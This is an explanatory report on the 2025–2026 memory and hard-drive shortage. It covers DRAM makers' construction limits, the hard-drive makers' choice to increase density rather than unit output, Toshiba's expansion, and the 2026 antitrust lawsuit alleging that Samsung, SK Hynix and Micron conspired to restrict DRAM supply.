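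SK Hynix's equipment orders suggest that it may be starting slowly at Yongin. The first three cleanrooms there have room for 150,000 wafers a month and were due to begin operating in 2027, according to a news report reposted on SemiWiki (2026). But in July, Wang (2026) reported in *SK Hynix reportedly starts ordering equipment for Yongin fab* that the company's first orders were for equipment to process about 20,000 a month. Makers usually equip a cleanroom in steps, and SK Hynix can order more. Still, for part of 2027 it may have more floor space than it has equipment to fill, and it could be holding back some purchases until it is surer of demand.

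SK Hynix did speed up its construction. It brought the opening of the first Yongin cleanroom, which was already under construction, forward by three months, from May to February 2027. It gained more time, about a year, by deciding to start the second factory earlier. In March 2026 it had expected to start building around the third quarter of 2028, but by August it had moved the start to July 2027. Even so, the company warned in June that faster building would not be enough to meet AI demand, according to Wang (2026), in *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*.

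### Workers, permits and electricity

On its June 2026 earnings call, Micron listed what was slowing new factories around the world: long construction times, too few workers with critical trade skills, complex rules and permits, and the need for more energy infrastructure. Governments can relax some of these limits. South Korea, for instance, let strategic technology companies build up to 1.4 times the usual floor area on a site, and SK Hynix used the change to add cleanroom space at Yongin.

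Micron did not name equipment or materials as constraints in June, and its spending also suggests that it mainly lacked buildings. Most of the increase in its capital budget in March was for cleanrooms and other facilities, and Tongluo was the largest item. Micron also expected construction spending to grow faster than equipment spending in both fiscal 2026 and fiscal 2027. Equipment was a constraint in flash, where Soderbery described a year-long wait for new tools.

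The range of products customers wanted was a smaller problem. Moore said that if a customer such as Apple orders 8-, 12- and 16-gigabyte modules at the same time, the factory has to switch between them, which lowers its total output.

### What the makers could do within a year

The makers upgraded existing lines, which was the quickest way to produce more. Micron expected that by mid-2026 its newest DRAM process would make most of its DRAM bits and its newest flash process most of its flash bits. But each new process adds less output than the one before, and Micron gave these shrinking gains as one reason DRAM supply could not grow faster.

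Makers could also convert factory space from one product to another. SK Hynix planned to raise its DRAM production to about 600,000 wafers a month in the second half of 2026 while pulling back on flash, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity in 2H26 to Match Samsung* (2025). This shift helped DRAM buyers but worsened the flash shortage.

The makers could gain little more output by reversing their production cuts of 2023. By December 2025 Micron was already trying to get as much as it could from its existing factories. The cuts in investment did the lasting damage, because they left companies without equipment they could have used in the shortage.

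Some makers found extra space elsewhere. Micron started a new production line at its plant in Manassas, Virginia, and bought the Tongluo plant. CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* mentions that memory makers could also partner with other chipmakers and convert those companies' plants. Judging by Tongluo, a partnership begun in January 2026 would have produced little before mid-2027.

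Micron's figures show that more spending could add little output in the short run. When Micron added $5 billion to its capital budget in March 2026, it raised its forecast for the industry's DRAM growth that year only from around 20% to the low 20s, and expected to grow at about the same rate itself. Evertiq reports that in the quarter to early September 2026, Micron's DRAM shipments rose by only a mid-single-digit percentage from the previous quarter, while prices rose by a high-teens percentage.

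Micron's gross margin that quarter was 87%, which put its costs at 13% of the price. With costs that low, a maker in the earlier output example would gain by expanding alone, so Micron had good reason to ship every extra chip it could. Its slow growth is therefore better evidence of a physical limit than its complaints about construction. However, a maker might still have held back if it expected its rivals to expand in response.

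Flash makers had more choice. Sandisk declined to add wafers while it waited for longer contracts. China's YMTC was building three factories that would more than double its capacity by the end of 2027, according to *Why the Memory Crunch Is Almost Impossible to Solve* (Ramkumar, Winkler and Huang, 2026). YMTC is smaller than the leading makers, so it can double more easily, but its plans show that a flash company willing to build several factories at once could grow much faster than its rivals chose to.

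### How past caution became a physical limit

Ramkumar and colleagues blame the shortage on both the makers' caution and the time it takes to build factories. Construction time limited supply in 2026 largely because the makers' caution in 2022 and 2023 had left them without buildings that they could not put up in time later.

The clearest example is Cheongju, where SK Hynix announced in September 2022 that it would start extending its M15 factory that October and finish in early 2025, according to a release on TechPowerUp. It would decide on another factory, M17, after reviewing business conditions, including the chip cycle. In the same release, its vice chairman credited the company's growth to bold investment during crises. Weeks later, SK Hynix cut its planned 2023 investment by more than half.

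SK Hynix presented the M15X project again in April 2024, with completion now due in November 2025. M17 was delayed until August 2026. The company allows 22 months from the start of construction to M17's first cleanroom, so it could have had that cleanroom by the end of 2024 if it had started building in early 2023.

SK Hynix could hardly have known in 2022 how much memory AI companies would want four years later, and it was about to make heavy losses. But a building costs far less than a working factory. At M15X, the building accounted for about a quarter of the planned investment. A company could in principle put up the shell and buy the equipment only when demand justified it. Samsung has adopted this "Shell First" strategy for P5, and in 2023 it was the maker best able to afford such a strategy.

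By late 2025 the makers had much better information and far more cash. SK Hynix had sold nearly all of its 2026 output by October 2025 but did not approve M17 until ten months later. If it had approved M17 that October and kept to the same construction schedule, the first cleanroom would open around February 2028 instead of December 2028.

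## Why did Seagate and Western Digital add no new factories?

Seagate and Western Digital had more choice about whether to expand than the DRAM makers. A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion, but Toshiba, the smallest of the three hard-drive makers, expected in October 2026 to double its data center output for about $380 million. In a single quarter, Seagate had almost four times that much left over after paying for its own equipment. Seagate and Western Digital could have afforded to make more drives, but they kept the number roughly flat and increased the capacity of each drive.

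### More data from the same number of drives

A hard drive contains a stack of spinning disks. A head moves across each surface and writes data by magnetizing small patches of it. A maker can raise a drive's capacity by fitting more disks into the case or by packing the patches closer together.

Packing the magnetized patches on a disk closer together is difficult because small patches lose their magnetization easily. The disk then needs a material that holds its magnetization more firmly, but an ordinary head is too weak to write on such a material. Heat-assisted magnetic recording (HAMR) solves this with a laser that briefly heats the spot while the head writes. M Report's *Toshiba to Mass-Produce 40TB HAMR HDDs Starting in 2028* explains that the heat lowers the material's resistance to being remagnetized. The spot holds its data once it cools. Toshiba estimates that HAMR can more than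 double a drive's capacity compared with its current method, which uses microwaves.

Seagate was furthest ahead with HAMR. Its Mozaic 4 drives hold up to 44 terabytes on ten disks. On October 27, 2026, Seagate told investors that HAMR would account for about half of its nearline exabytes by the end of the year, according to a transcript on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (鲍, in *希捷电话会*). Seagate planned to send customers drives larger than 50 terabytes for testing by the end of 2027, and had reached 8 terabytes per disk in the lab.

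Western Digital was still selling drives of up to 40 terabytes that use an older recording method, and planned to ship HAMR drives in volume in the first half of 2027. Its second HAMR design would have 11 disks of 5 terabytes each, according to Wallstreetcn's account of its October call (鲍, in *西部数据电话会*). Toshiba (2025) tested a stack of 12 disks, up from the usual ten in its data center drives, and aimed to sell 40-terabyte drives in 2027 without HAMR. Seagate preferred to stay at ten disks because extra disks add cost and mechanical complexity.

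Suppose a maker produces 10 million drives a year and never adds another.

| Design | Terabytes per drive | Exabytes a year | Increase over the first design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 disks of 3 terabytes | 30 | 300 | – |
| 11 disks of 3 terabytes | 33 | 330 | 10% |
| 10 disks of 4 terabytes | 40 | 400 | 33% |
| 10 disks of 5 terabytes | 50 | 500 | 67% |
| 11 disks of 5 terabytes | 55 | 550 | 83% |

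The maker would switch gradually. If half its drives had moved from 3-terabyte to 4-terabyte disks, it would ship 350 exabytes, or 17% more than before.

Seagate expected to raise its nearline exabytes by about 25% a year in this way, which requires capacity per drive to double roughly every three years. That growth gets harder to sustain because each added terabyte per disk is a smaller percentage gain. Going from 3 to 4 terabytes adds 33%, while going from 5 to 6 adds only 20%. The laboratory disk holds about twice as much as those in Mozaic 4, so it would cover about three years of growth if Seagate could mass-produce it.

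HAMR drives take longer to make, so Seagate was buying extra tools just to keep its unit output steady. Chief executive Dave Mosley told investors in July that its factories also had to stop briefly when they moved from 3-terabyte to 4-terabyte disks, according to another Wallstreetcn article (龙, in *希捷电话会*).

Buyers benefit from larger drives too. A data center that stores the same data on fewer drives needs fewer racks and less power, according to Pulse 2.0's *Seagate Reports $1.29 Billion Q4 Profit And $3.18 Billion Fiscal 2026 Profit*. Makers that can do either therefore have good reason to build larger drives rather than more drives.

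But rising density also makes extra factories riskier. If capacity per drive and demand for storage both grow by 25% a year, the industry needs the same number of drives every year. If demand growth slows to 15%, it needs 8% fewer drives the next year (1.15 / 1.25 = 0.92). A maker that had just added a factory could then have idle lines even though customers were buying 15% more storage. If demand instead grows by 40%, the industry needs 12% more drives, and there is a shortage if nobody builds them.

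### How a dozen makers became three

Drive makers' unit sales had been shrinking for years, and much of the industry had been built for customers who no longer wanted its products. The industry shipped about 650 million drives in 2010, mostly for PCs. Then laptops switched to SSDs, and by the third quarter of 2024 it was shipping 32 million a quarter, or under 130 million a year.

The industry had also seen how a shortage could raise profits. In October 2011, floods in Thailand stopped the factories where Western Digital made about 60% of its drives and disrupted suppliers across the industry. Worldwide shipments fell by roughly 30% in the last quarter of the year, and prices jumped. Seagate's drive factories weren't flooded, and its gross margin rose from about 20% in the quarter before the floods to 37% by early 2012. Drive makers restored the lost capacity just as the PC market began to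 shrink.

At about the same time, two mergers reduced the number of makers from five to three. Seagate bought Samsung's hard-drive business in December 2011, and Western Digital bought Hitachi's in March 2012. American and European regulators allowed the Hitachi deal on condition that Western Digital sell some of its 3.5-inch drive production assets to Toshiba. They wanted to strengthen Toshiba as a third competitor in that size, which is also the size data centers use. Toshiba went on to expand in 2026.

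Mitsuru Igami and Kosuke Uetake (2020) studied how this consolidation affected competition in *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*. Their data cover 1996 to 2016, during which the number of makers fell from about a dozen to three. They built a model in which each company decides whether to invest in better technology, merge with a rival or leave the market, and fitted it to the industry's history.

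Igami and Uetake found that the incentive to innovate rises as the number of makers grows from one to a few, then levels off. Blocking mergers can keep prices lower by preserving competition, but a company that cannot sell itself to a rival has less to gain from staying in the business and investing. In Igami and Uetake's simulations of different merger policies, a rule that blocks mergers once only three makers remain came close to the best balance between these two effects.

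The race to develop HAMR fits the finding that three rivals can be enough to sustain innovation. But the study does not settle whether three are enough to keep a market well supplied. Its model assumes that each company sets its output independently in every period, so it cannot be used to test whether three makers would learn not to take market share from one another. Neither Seagate nor Western Digital tried to sell more drives in 2026, although they competed hard to offer the one with the highest capacity.

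The 2023 slump also made the companies cautious, because it hit sales to data centers, which were supposed to replace sales for PCs. Seagate's revenue fell from $11.7 billion in the fiscal year ending in mid-2022 to $7.4 billion the next year. It lost about $530 million that year, although $300 million of that was a penalty for selling drives to the Chinese company Huawei in breach of American export rules. Makers also expected flash to keep taking business from hard drives, so a new factory might have been profitable for only a few years.

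### Sold out, under contract and still not building

In early 2026, Western Digital's chief executive, Irving Tan, told investors that the company had sold almost all of its output for the year. It had firm orders from its seven largest customers through 2026. It also had agreements with three of its five largest customers, two running through 2027 and one through 2028.

Customers wanted longer commitments as the year went on. By late July, Seagate had allocated most of its nearline output through 2028. Mosley said some customers were offering more than the contract price for any extra output. In August, Western Digital was discussing agreements that would run to 2031 (杨, in *西部数据电话会*). By October, some of Seagate's agreements extended to 2030, and Mosley said customers had already booked anything it could make beyond its plan.

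These commitments were less complete than they sounded. Western Digital said it could see demand from its top customers through 2030 or 2031, but knowing customers' plans is weaker than having their orders. Seagate had fixed prices and drive types for 2027 but expected to start settling those for 2028 over the next few quarters. An allocation guarantees the customer a share of output, but the seller still bears the risk that prices will fall before delivery.

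Despite these longer commitments, Seagate and Western Digital repeated in October that they would add no unit capacity. Mosley argued that denser drives were the most effective way to help customers store more, and Tan said denser drives also brought Western Digital the most profit.

The companies' results support Tan's point. The gross margins in the table below are adjusted to exclude some costs, such as stock-based pay. Western Digital's capex is its operating cash flow minus its free cash flow, as given in Western Digital (2025), *WD Reports Fiscal Third Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026) and *WD Reports Fiscal Fourth Quarter and Fiscal Year 2026 Financial Results* (2026). Seagate's figures come from a Wallstreetcn summary of its results (鲍, *希捷科技Q1财季营收同比增长61%，自由现金流、毛利率齐创纪录新高*).

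| Company | Quarter ending | Revenue | Gross margin | Capex | Share of revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Digital | Oct. 2025 | $2.82 billion | 43.9% | $73 million | 2.6% | Western Digital; *Earnings call transcript* |
| Western Digital | Apr. 2026 | $3.34 billion | 50.5% | About $140 million | About 4% | Western Digital |
| Western Digital | July 2026 | $3.75 billion | 54.4% | About $110 million | About 3% | Western Digital |
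| Seagate | Oct. 2025 | $2.63 billion | 40.1% | $105 million | 4.0% | 鲍 |
| Seagate | Oct. 2026 | $4.23 billion | 57.8% | $211 million | 5.0% | 鲍 |

Western Digital's margin rose again in the quarter to early October 2026, to 58.1%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Western Digital Q1 2027* (2026). Its revenue was 55% higher than a year earlier and its average price per terabyte was 28% higher, so the exabytes it shipped must have grown by about 21% (1.55 / 1.28 ≈ 1.21). Its price increases were small at the start of the shortage, but by the autumn they contributed more to its growth than volume did.

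Seagate's revenue grew by 61% over the same year, while the cost of the products it sold grew by only 13%. Romano, its finance chief, attributed part of the price increases to more expensive outside components. But passing on higher costs could not by itself have raised the company's margin by almost 18 percentage points.

Seagate doubled its capital spending in a year and Western Digital planned to raise its own, but neither planned to make more drives. Seagate's spending stayed within its target of 4–6% of revenue. Western Digital expected to spend slightly more than 4–6% of revenue for two years, on heads, disk technology and factory automation. At its latest revenue, 6% would be about $1 billion a year, more than twice its rate of spending in the spring. It also planned to spend $1 billion in Japan by 2030, on research, hiring and work with universities (李, in *东芝豪掷600亿日元扩产HDD、产能拟翻倍，希捷科技盘前跌超10%*).

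Published estimates of the shortfall are rough. The investment bank Morgan Stanley said in October that the shortfall in 2028 would still be larger than the output Toshiba planned to add. That increase works out at roughly 200 exabytes a year, based on Toshiba's 11% share and the two larger makers' shipments in late 2025. This is more than Seagate shipped in any quarter of 2025. If Morgan Stanley was right, customers would have bought considerably more drives than the industry intended to make.

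Seagate and Western Digital could not have closed that gap quickly. Bernstein met Seagate's managers in August and reported that a new factory would take at least two years. The managers told Bernstein they had no plans to build one. A factory started in late 2025, when customers were already waiting a year for drives, could have been running by about the end of 2027.

### Toshiba breaks ranks

On October 2, 2026, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that Toshiba would spend about 60 billion yen ($380 million) on its plant in the Philippines. Toshiba aimed to double its data center drive capacity from the 2025 level within fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028 (Evertiq, *Toshiba to double HDD capacity for AI data centres*, 2026). It was the company's first large investment in hard drives in about five years. The previous one, in 2021, expanded nearline production, also in the Philippines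 (Gonzales, *Toshiba Philippines to expand capacity*, 2021).

Toshiba's announcement referred to annual storage capacity rather than the number of drives, according to the Chinese news service Cailianshe (财联社's *东芝宣布大举扩产HDD 希捷、西数股价重挫* (2026)). The plan included new production lines as well as drives that hold up to 40% more. If every new drive held 40% more, Toshiba would need to make 43% more of them to double its storage capacity (2 / 1.4 ≈ 1.43). So unlike its rivals, Toshiba was planning to make more drives. It also planned to automate testing and cleanroom work, which would cut the number of extra workers it needed by about 40%.

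Part of the expansion was already running. Toshiba announced the first shipment from an expanded nearline production line in the Philippines in an October 2 headline in its *News Center*.

Toshiba had 11% of the market in 2025, against 47% and 42% for its two rivals, and its average drive held less than 9 terabytes, compared with 14 for theirs (快科技's *第三大HDD硬盘厂商东芝宣布扩产* (2026)). It aimed for a 30% share in the medium term. It planned to mass-produce 65-terabyte drives by 2030, but its HAMR drives would not reach full production until fiscal 2028. Tan remarked later that month that a company unable to raise density as fast as its rivals has to make more drives to keep its share.

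In response, Seagate's shares fell by more than 16% at one point and closed 10.2% lower, at $848.99, according to Insider Monkey's *Toshiba Is Doubling Hard Drive Output*. Western Digital's fell by more than 14% at one point and also closed about 10% lower. The fall was specific to hard drives. Other memory shares were little affected in early trading, according to Moadel's *Seagate Tumbles 10%, Western Digital Drops 7%* (2026), and the Nasdaq index reached a record the same day. Seagate has more than 200 million shares, so it lost roughly $20 billion in market value, about 50 times the cost of Toshiba's plan.

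### Why a small expansion moved prices so much

The supply Toshiba was adding does not explain a fall of that size. Suppose the industry shipped 100 units of storage in 2025, including 11 from Toshiba, and every maker could increase its shipments by 25% a year by making denser drives.

| | 2025 | 2027, all grow 25% a year | 2027, Toshiba doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Seagate and Western Digital | 89 | 139 | 139 |
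| Industry total | 100 | 156 | 161 |
| Toshiba's share | 11% | 11% | 14% |

Toshiba's doubling of capacity would make the industry's 2027 output only about 3% higher than it would otherwise be. Wallstreetcn's analysis (高, *东芝扩产真正的风险*) puts Toshiba's share after the expansion at about 20%, but that assumes other manufacturers don't expand. To reach a 30% share within five years, in a market growing by 25% a year, Toshiba would have to ship about eight times as much as it did in 2025.

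Even the extra 3% was uncertain, because Toshiba buys its heads and disks, whereas Seagate and Western Digital make their own. Toshiba named TDK as its partner for heads and Resonac for disks in a 2024 release. Citi analysts argued that these suppliers would also have to expand substantially, which would limit how much Toshiba could add. Toshiba's $380 million therefore understates the full cost of doubling output. Shares of Veeco, which sells equipment for making heads, rose 11% that day, so investors seem to have expected someone to buy more of it.

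The better explanation is that Toshiba had disproved an assumption behind the high share prices. In August, Bernstein had made Seagate its top pick partly because none of the three makers was adding drives. Seagate's shares had roughly tripled since the start of the year, even after the October fall. Shares at that price depend on profits many years ahead, which depend on supply staying tight after current contracts expire.

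Toshiba's timing made this worse for its rivals, because cloud companies were negotiating agreements that would end between 2029 and 2031. Analysts at the brokerage Rosenblatt said the expansion gave these buyers extra bargaining power. A buyer could benefit without switching to Toshiba, as long as Seagate believed it might switch. Toshiba's extra drives could also matter sooner than some analysts thought. Those analysts took comfort from contracts that already covered 2027 and 2028, but Seagate had not yet agreed its 2028 prices.

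Restraint among three drive makers is fragile because each has to trust the other two not to expand, and a maker as small as Toshiba loses little when prices fall. Toshiba could also win orders its rivals couldn't fill. Customers had reason to encourage Toshiba to expand, since a stronger third supplier would help them in later negotiations.

But if one company expands, the others can still hold back. In the example above, if Seagate and Western Digital responded to Toshiba by making 10% more drives, they would add nearly 14 units of storage. That is almost three times Toshiba's extra 5, so their response would affect prices more than Toshiba's first move. On their October calls, both declined to expand capacity. Mosley told analysts that adding meaningful hard-drive capacity took heavy investment in research and technology, and was far harder than plugging in a few machines.

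Their answer did not restore investors' confidence. Seagate's shares closed at $667.85 on October 27, 21% below their close on the day of Toshiba's news. Seagate then reported record margins and beat analysts' forecasts, but its shares fell by as much as another 8% in after-hours trading. Toshiba was probably only one cause, since a share that has more than doubled in a year can fall for many reasons. Still, investors had heard both large makers promise not to build, and they valued that promise much less than they had in September.

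## Did the makers restrain supply together?

Nobody has proved that the makers agreed to limit supply during the AI shortage. But on November 14, 2026, a federal judge in California found it plausible that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had conspired to restrict the supply of conventional DRAM, and let a lawsuit against them proceed. The other three companies in Gallagher's January column, Sandisk, Western Digital and Seagate, are not defendants, and the case does not concern flash or hard drives.

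### Where the law draws the line

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade but lets them reach the same decision separately. The owners of two gas stations on opposite corners can see each other's signs and change their prices almost together. One owner can legally raise the price and wait to see whether the other follows, but the two commit a crime if they call each other first and settle on a price.

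Courts use the term conscious parallelism for companies holding back supply in response to their rivals without an agreement, which is legal. Judges acknowledge that customers can end up paying as much as they would to a cartel. *In re Dynamic Random Access Memory* (2020), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in an earlier DRAM case, explains that the law permits such behavior "because there is no remedy". A judge can order companies to stop conspiring, but would have to set their prices to stop them from taking account of their rivals.

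The US Supreme Court set the test for these lawsuits in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Court held that similar behavior alone was not enough for a lawsuit to proceed. The complaint must also contain facts that suggest a "preceding agreement" and move the claim "across the line from conceivable to plausible". The Court required this partly because plaintiffs whose complaint passes the test can demand the defendants' internal documents, which is very expensive in antitrust cases.

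Lawyers call the additional facts "plus factors". They have to fit an agreement better than separate decisions. One example is a move so risky that no reasonable company would make it without knowing that its rivals would do the same. Another is a complicated change in pricing that several companies make at the same time for no other apparent reason. At this stage the plaintiffs only have to show that an agreement is a plausible explanation, not that it is the more likely one.

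### The cartel of 1998 to 2002

The DRAM makers have conspired before. The US Justice Department began a criminal investigation in June 2002, and Micron agreed to cooperate in exchange for amnesty (Delaware Attorney General, *Attorney General Carl C. Danberg Announces Lawsuit Against DRAM Manufacturers*, 2006). Samsung pleaded guilty and paid $300 million, then the second-largest criminal antitrust fine in US history (Department of Justice, *Samsung Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $300 Million Criminal Fine*, 2005). Hynix, now SK Hynix, paid $185 million, Infineon $160 million, and Elpida $84 million.

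The companies had fixed the prices they charged Dell, Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, Apple, IBM and Gateway by email, by phone and in meetings. Infineon employees served four to six months in jail, according to the Department of Justice. A regional sales manager at Micron admitted withholding and altering documents that a grand jury had demanded, and served six months of home detention. Delaware and 33 other states then sued seven makers, including Micron, alleging that the industry's leaders had also agreed to trim production.

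DW reported that ten companies coordinated prices in Europe from July 1998 to June 2002. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2010) announced fines of €331 million, but Micron again paid nothing, because it had revealed the cartel.

All three of today's large DRAM makers have been willing to break the law in the past, which makes a new conspiracy more believable. But the old cartel of ten companies needed extensive contact and still could not prevent the crash of 2001. Three companies can follow one another much more easily without talking, so they have less need to conspire.

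### Why the lawsuits of 2018 failed

In 2018, buyers of phones, computers and tablets sued Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron over the previous boom. They alleged that the three, with 96% of the market, had "conspired in plain sight" by raising supply only 15–20% a year while expecting demand to grow 20–25%. Prices rose by 350%, according to the complaint.

Judge Jeffrey White accepted that the makers had acted in parallel but found no facts that suggested an agreement. Samsung had slowed its supply in the third quarter of 2016, and the others followed a quarter later. White saw this as a leader taking a risk and its rivals copying it. If they had agreed beforehand, they would presumably have moved together. According to the complaint, Samsung had also cut supply by itself in late 2015, which weakened the claim that such a cut was too dangerous to make alone.

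The plaintiffs' witness said that industry standards meetings gave the makers a chance to discuss future volumes. But White wanted to know who had said what to whom, and the complaint did not include those details. White agreed that the old cartel made a conspiracy more likely, but not by enough to sustain the claim. In November 2020, the district court dismissed the federal claim and refused to let the plaintiffs rewrite it, because they had already rewritten it once and repeated much of the same material.

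White dismissed a further class action in September 2021, after finding that the makers operated in a legal oligopoly, according to the Daily Journal's *Chip manufacturers didn't collude to fix prices, US judge rules* (2021). In *Indirect Purchaser v. Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd* (2022), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the 2020 dismissal on March 7, 2022, finding that the complaint did not plausibly suggest an agreement. The court declined to reconsider in May, according to *Full 9th Circ. Won't Review Antitrust Suit Against Chipmakers* (2022) by O'Melveny, Samsung's law firm. O'Melveny's *Making History* adds that people who had bought DRAM directly from the makers then dropped their own appeal.

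### The 2026 lawsuit

Seventeen consumers and small businesses from five states filed *Garciaguirre v. Samsung Electronics* on June 25, 2026, in the same federal court district. They had bought DRAM, or products containing it, through other companies, and they want to represent everyone who did the same. They sued under the Sherman Act and the laws of California, Florida, Minnesota, New York and Wisconsin.

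Plaintiffs in a US complaint allege that Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which together have more than 91% of DRAM revenue, began cutting production together in late 2022. The makers then moved capacity to HBM and announced within one quarter that they would stop making DDR4, the generation of ordinary DRAM before DDR5. The complaint calls this behavior "contrary to all economic and business logic", according to MLex's *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron accused in US of fixing DRAM prices* (2026).

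The complaint also alleges that prices rose 697%, to almost eight times their earlier level. Accounts of the complaint differ on how long this took. LitNews' *Judge Refuses to Dismiss DRAM Supply Conspiracy Suit Against Samsung, SK Hynix* (2026) gives 18 months, while TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix, Micron Face U.S. Class-Action Lawsuit Over Alleged DRAM Supply* (2026) reports a rise of about 700% over four years.

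The companies deny wrongdoing. In September they jointly asked the court to dismiss the suit as a "repackaged version" of the case they had already won, according to Law360's *Samsung, Other Chipmakers Want Price-Fixing Suit Tossed*. They argued that competitors in a market with few sellers naturally watch each other "like hawks", a phrase White had used. According to Levine's *Judge Lets Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron DRAM Suit Proceed* (2026), Judge Noël Wise replied that the alleged behavior was "more akin to hawks flying in formation", which hawks do not ordinarily do.

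The table below pairs Wise's view of each allegation, as Levine and LitNews report it, with a reason a maker might have had for acting alone.

| Allegation | Judge Wise's view | Possible reason to act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Production cuts in 2022 and 2023 | Parallel conduct | Record losses |
| Shift of capacity to HBM | Not enough by itself | HBM was more profitable when the shift began |
| Long contracts for HBM, refusal of long contracts for ordinary DRAM | Suggests an agreement | Secure HBM sales, sell the rest at rising prices |
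| No expansion of ordinary DRAM at record prices | Suggests an agreement | No finished cleanroom to expand into |
| Delayed or halted factories | Suggests an agreement | Losses, permits, doubts about demand |
| End of DDR4 announced within one quarter | Suggests an agreement | Chinese competition |
| Near-identical questions to customers | Strongly suggests an agreement | Buyers were over-ordering |
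| Public statements to investors | No help to the plaintiffs | Investors reward restraint |

Wise set aside the claim that the makers had together stopped making the still older DDR3, because Micron kept making it. She also gave no weight to industry conferences and treated the small number of makers as favoring neither side.

The ruling lets the plaintiffs try to prove their case. The judge had to accept their allegations as true and could not weigh them against most of the evidence the makers would offer. For example, when the companies argued that they had left DDR4 because they feared Chinese competition, Wise answered that this fear "is not in the complaint", though it may still turn out to be the reason they left.

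As of December 5, 2026, nobody had proved any of the allegations, and the court had not yet decided whether the 17 plaintiffs could represent other buyers. The companies had until December 7 to file their formal answers. The court set the first case management conference for January 12, 2027.

### How strong are the new allegations?

The plaintiffs' most interesting evidence is what the makers asked their customers. The complaint alleges that in January 2026 each maker began asking buyers almost the same questions about how many chips they wanted, who would use them and whether the demand was real. The makers attributed the questions to booming AI demand, but Wise objected that AI had already been booming for years.

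But the shortage had become severe only a few months earlier, and buyers were probably over-ordering, so any maker would have wanted to know which orders were real. That explains why all three asked questions in January, but not why the questions were nearly identical, if they were. One maker could have seen another's list through a shared customer, or the three could have drawn up the questions together.

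The contracts are weaker evidence. Wise thought a company was unlikely to commit so much capacity to HBM, refuse long contracts for ordinary DRAM and, in Micron's case, close the consumer brand Crucial after 30 years without knowing what its rivals would do. But a maker acting alone would also have good reason to sell its most specialized product years ahead if it feared a glut, and to avoid fixing the price of ordinary DRAM if it expected that price to rise. Closing Crucial did not by itself reduce the supply of chips. Micron said it wanted to supply larger customers in faster-growing businesses (Burch, 2026, *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*).

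Wise also relied on the makers' failure to expand ordinary DRAM production at record prices. Economics gives the plaintiffs some support on this point. Expanding alone would have been profitable at Micron's 2026 margins, so its short-term interest would not easily explain a choice to hold back. White had taken the opposite view in 2020, that it was rational for makers in such a market to cut supply while demand was rising. But Micron was also short of finished factory space, which explains its slow growth better than unwillingness to expand does.

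Samsung's behavior in the last bust also doesn't fit a conspiracy well. SK Hynix and Micron announced production cuts three weeks apart in late 2022, and Samsung waited another four and a half months, until its profit had collapsed. Wise ruled that this delay was not long enough to defeat the claim at such an early stage. Even so, it seems more likely that Samsung hoped to outlast its rivals and then gave up. If there was an agreement, it more plausibly began after Samsung's cut than before it.

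### Does talk of discipline point to an agreement?

The makers have long talked about restraint in public. In June 2017, Micron praised the balance between supply and demand "as long as capital discipline is exercised", and Samsung told investors that it had no plans to add capacity. Both judges considered such statements, and neither thought they suggested a conspiracy.

Courts are right to treat a promise of supply discipline as weak evidence of a conspiracy, because a company would say much the same with or without an agreement. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose someone puts the chance of a conspiracy at 10%, and thinks conspirators would promise discipline 95% of the time and independent companies 85% of the time. Hearing the promise should raise the estimate only to about 11% (0.095 / 0.86). If the same person thinks conspirators would send customers near-identical questions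 60% of the time and independent companies 15% of the time, seeing such questions should raise the estimate from 10% to about 31% (0.06 / 0.195). This is why courts look for behavior that would be odd without an agreement.

Public statements can still help companies hold back together. Each maker learns from the others' earnings calls whether they plan to build, and can adjust its own plans without a private conversation. During the previous boom, Micron's managers said they learned about rivals this way, and one joked that competitors had not "sent us a memo". This is one way conscious parallelism works, and it is legal.

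A promise of discipline does not always mean restraint either, since Micron made one and its budget still grew. Seagate and Western Digital did hold back, but nobody has charged them with conspiring, and Toshiba, the third drive maker, expanded, which showed that it was not bound by any such promise.

### Did someone engineer the shortage?

People who call the shortage engineered mean different things. Bashir (2026), writing for the German hardware site igor'sLAB, called it "strategically managed scarcity", but described Samsung and SK Hynix as separately afraid of ending up with new factories and too few customers. Each company could have held back for that reason without coordinating with the other.

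Burch, of the research firm Contrary Research, suspected the buyers instead. By her estimate, OpenAI had contracted for 900,000 wafers a month, or 10.8 million a year, while its planned 10-gigawatt Stargate data centers would need only about 3 million in total. She suggested that OpenAI might be buying up memory so that people could not run AI models on their own devices.

The arithmetic does not support much suspicion. Burch counts 3 million processor boards at about half a wafer each, which makes 1.5 million wafers rather than 3 million. That correction would make the apparent excess larger, but the purchase figure of 900,000 wafers a month is even less reliable, because Burch does not expect the suppliers to reach that rate until close to 2029. Samsung and SK Hynix could together process about 1.3 million wafers a month in February 2026, so OpenAI would have needed 69% of their capacity.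 A South Korean presidential adviser spoke of 900,000 wafers "in 2029". If that was the total for the year, OpenAI would be buying less than even the smaller estimate of what Stargate needs. The announcement may well have frightened other buyers into stocking up, but OpenAI could not have taken that many chips off the market in 2026.

The most serious version of the claim is that the three DRAM makers, which had conspired before, learned from the 2023 bust that cutting output raises prices and agreed never to rebuild the surplus. Each moved wafers to HBM and signed contracts that made the move hard to reverse, which also assured the others that it would not flood the market for ordinary DRAM. They shut down DDR4 while many customers still needed it and turned away phone makers who wanted long contracts. When prices soared, none of them broke the agreement. On this account, AI demand was real,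 but the makers also used it as an excuse for a shortage they had prepared.

This account explains many facts, and it dates the agreement to 2023, early enough to have affected the supply of DRAM in 2026. A decision in late 2025 could hardly have changed that supply.

In 2023 Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were each losing billions of dollars and had good reason to cut back without an agreement. They also did not all cut back in the same way. Samsung did not reduce its investment, which would be strange if it had agreed to keep capacity down. In 2026 Micron raised its spending, and SK Hynix brought forward factories that would lower prices later in the decade. This spending would eventually have undermined an agreement to keep all memory scarce, but not necessarily one limited to ordinary DRAM, since much of the spending was for HBM.

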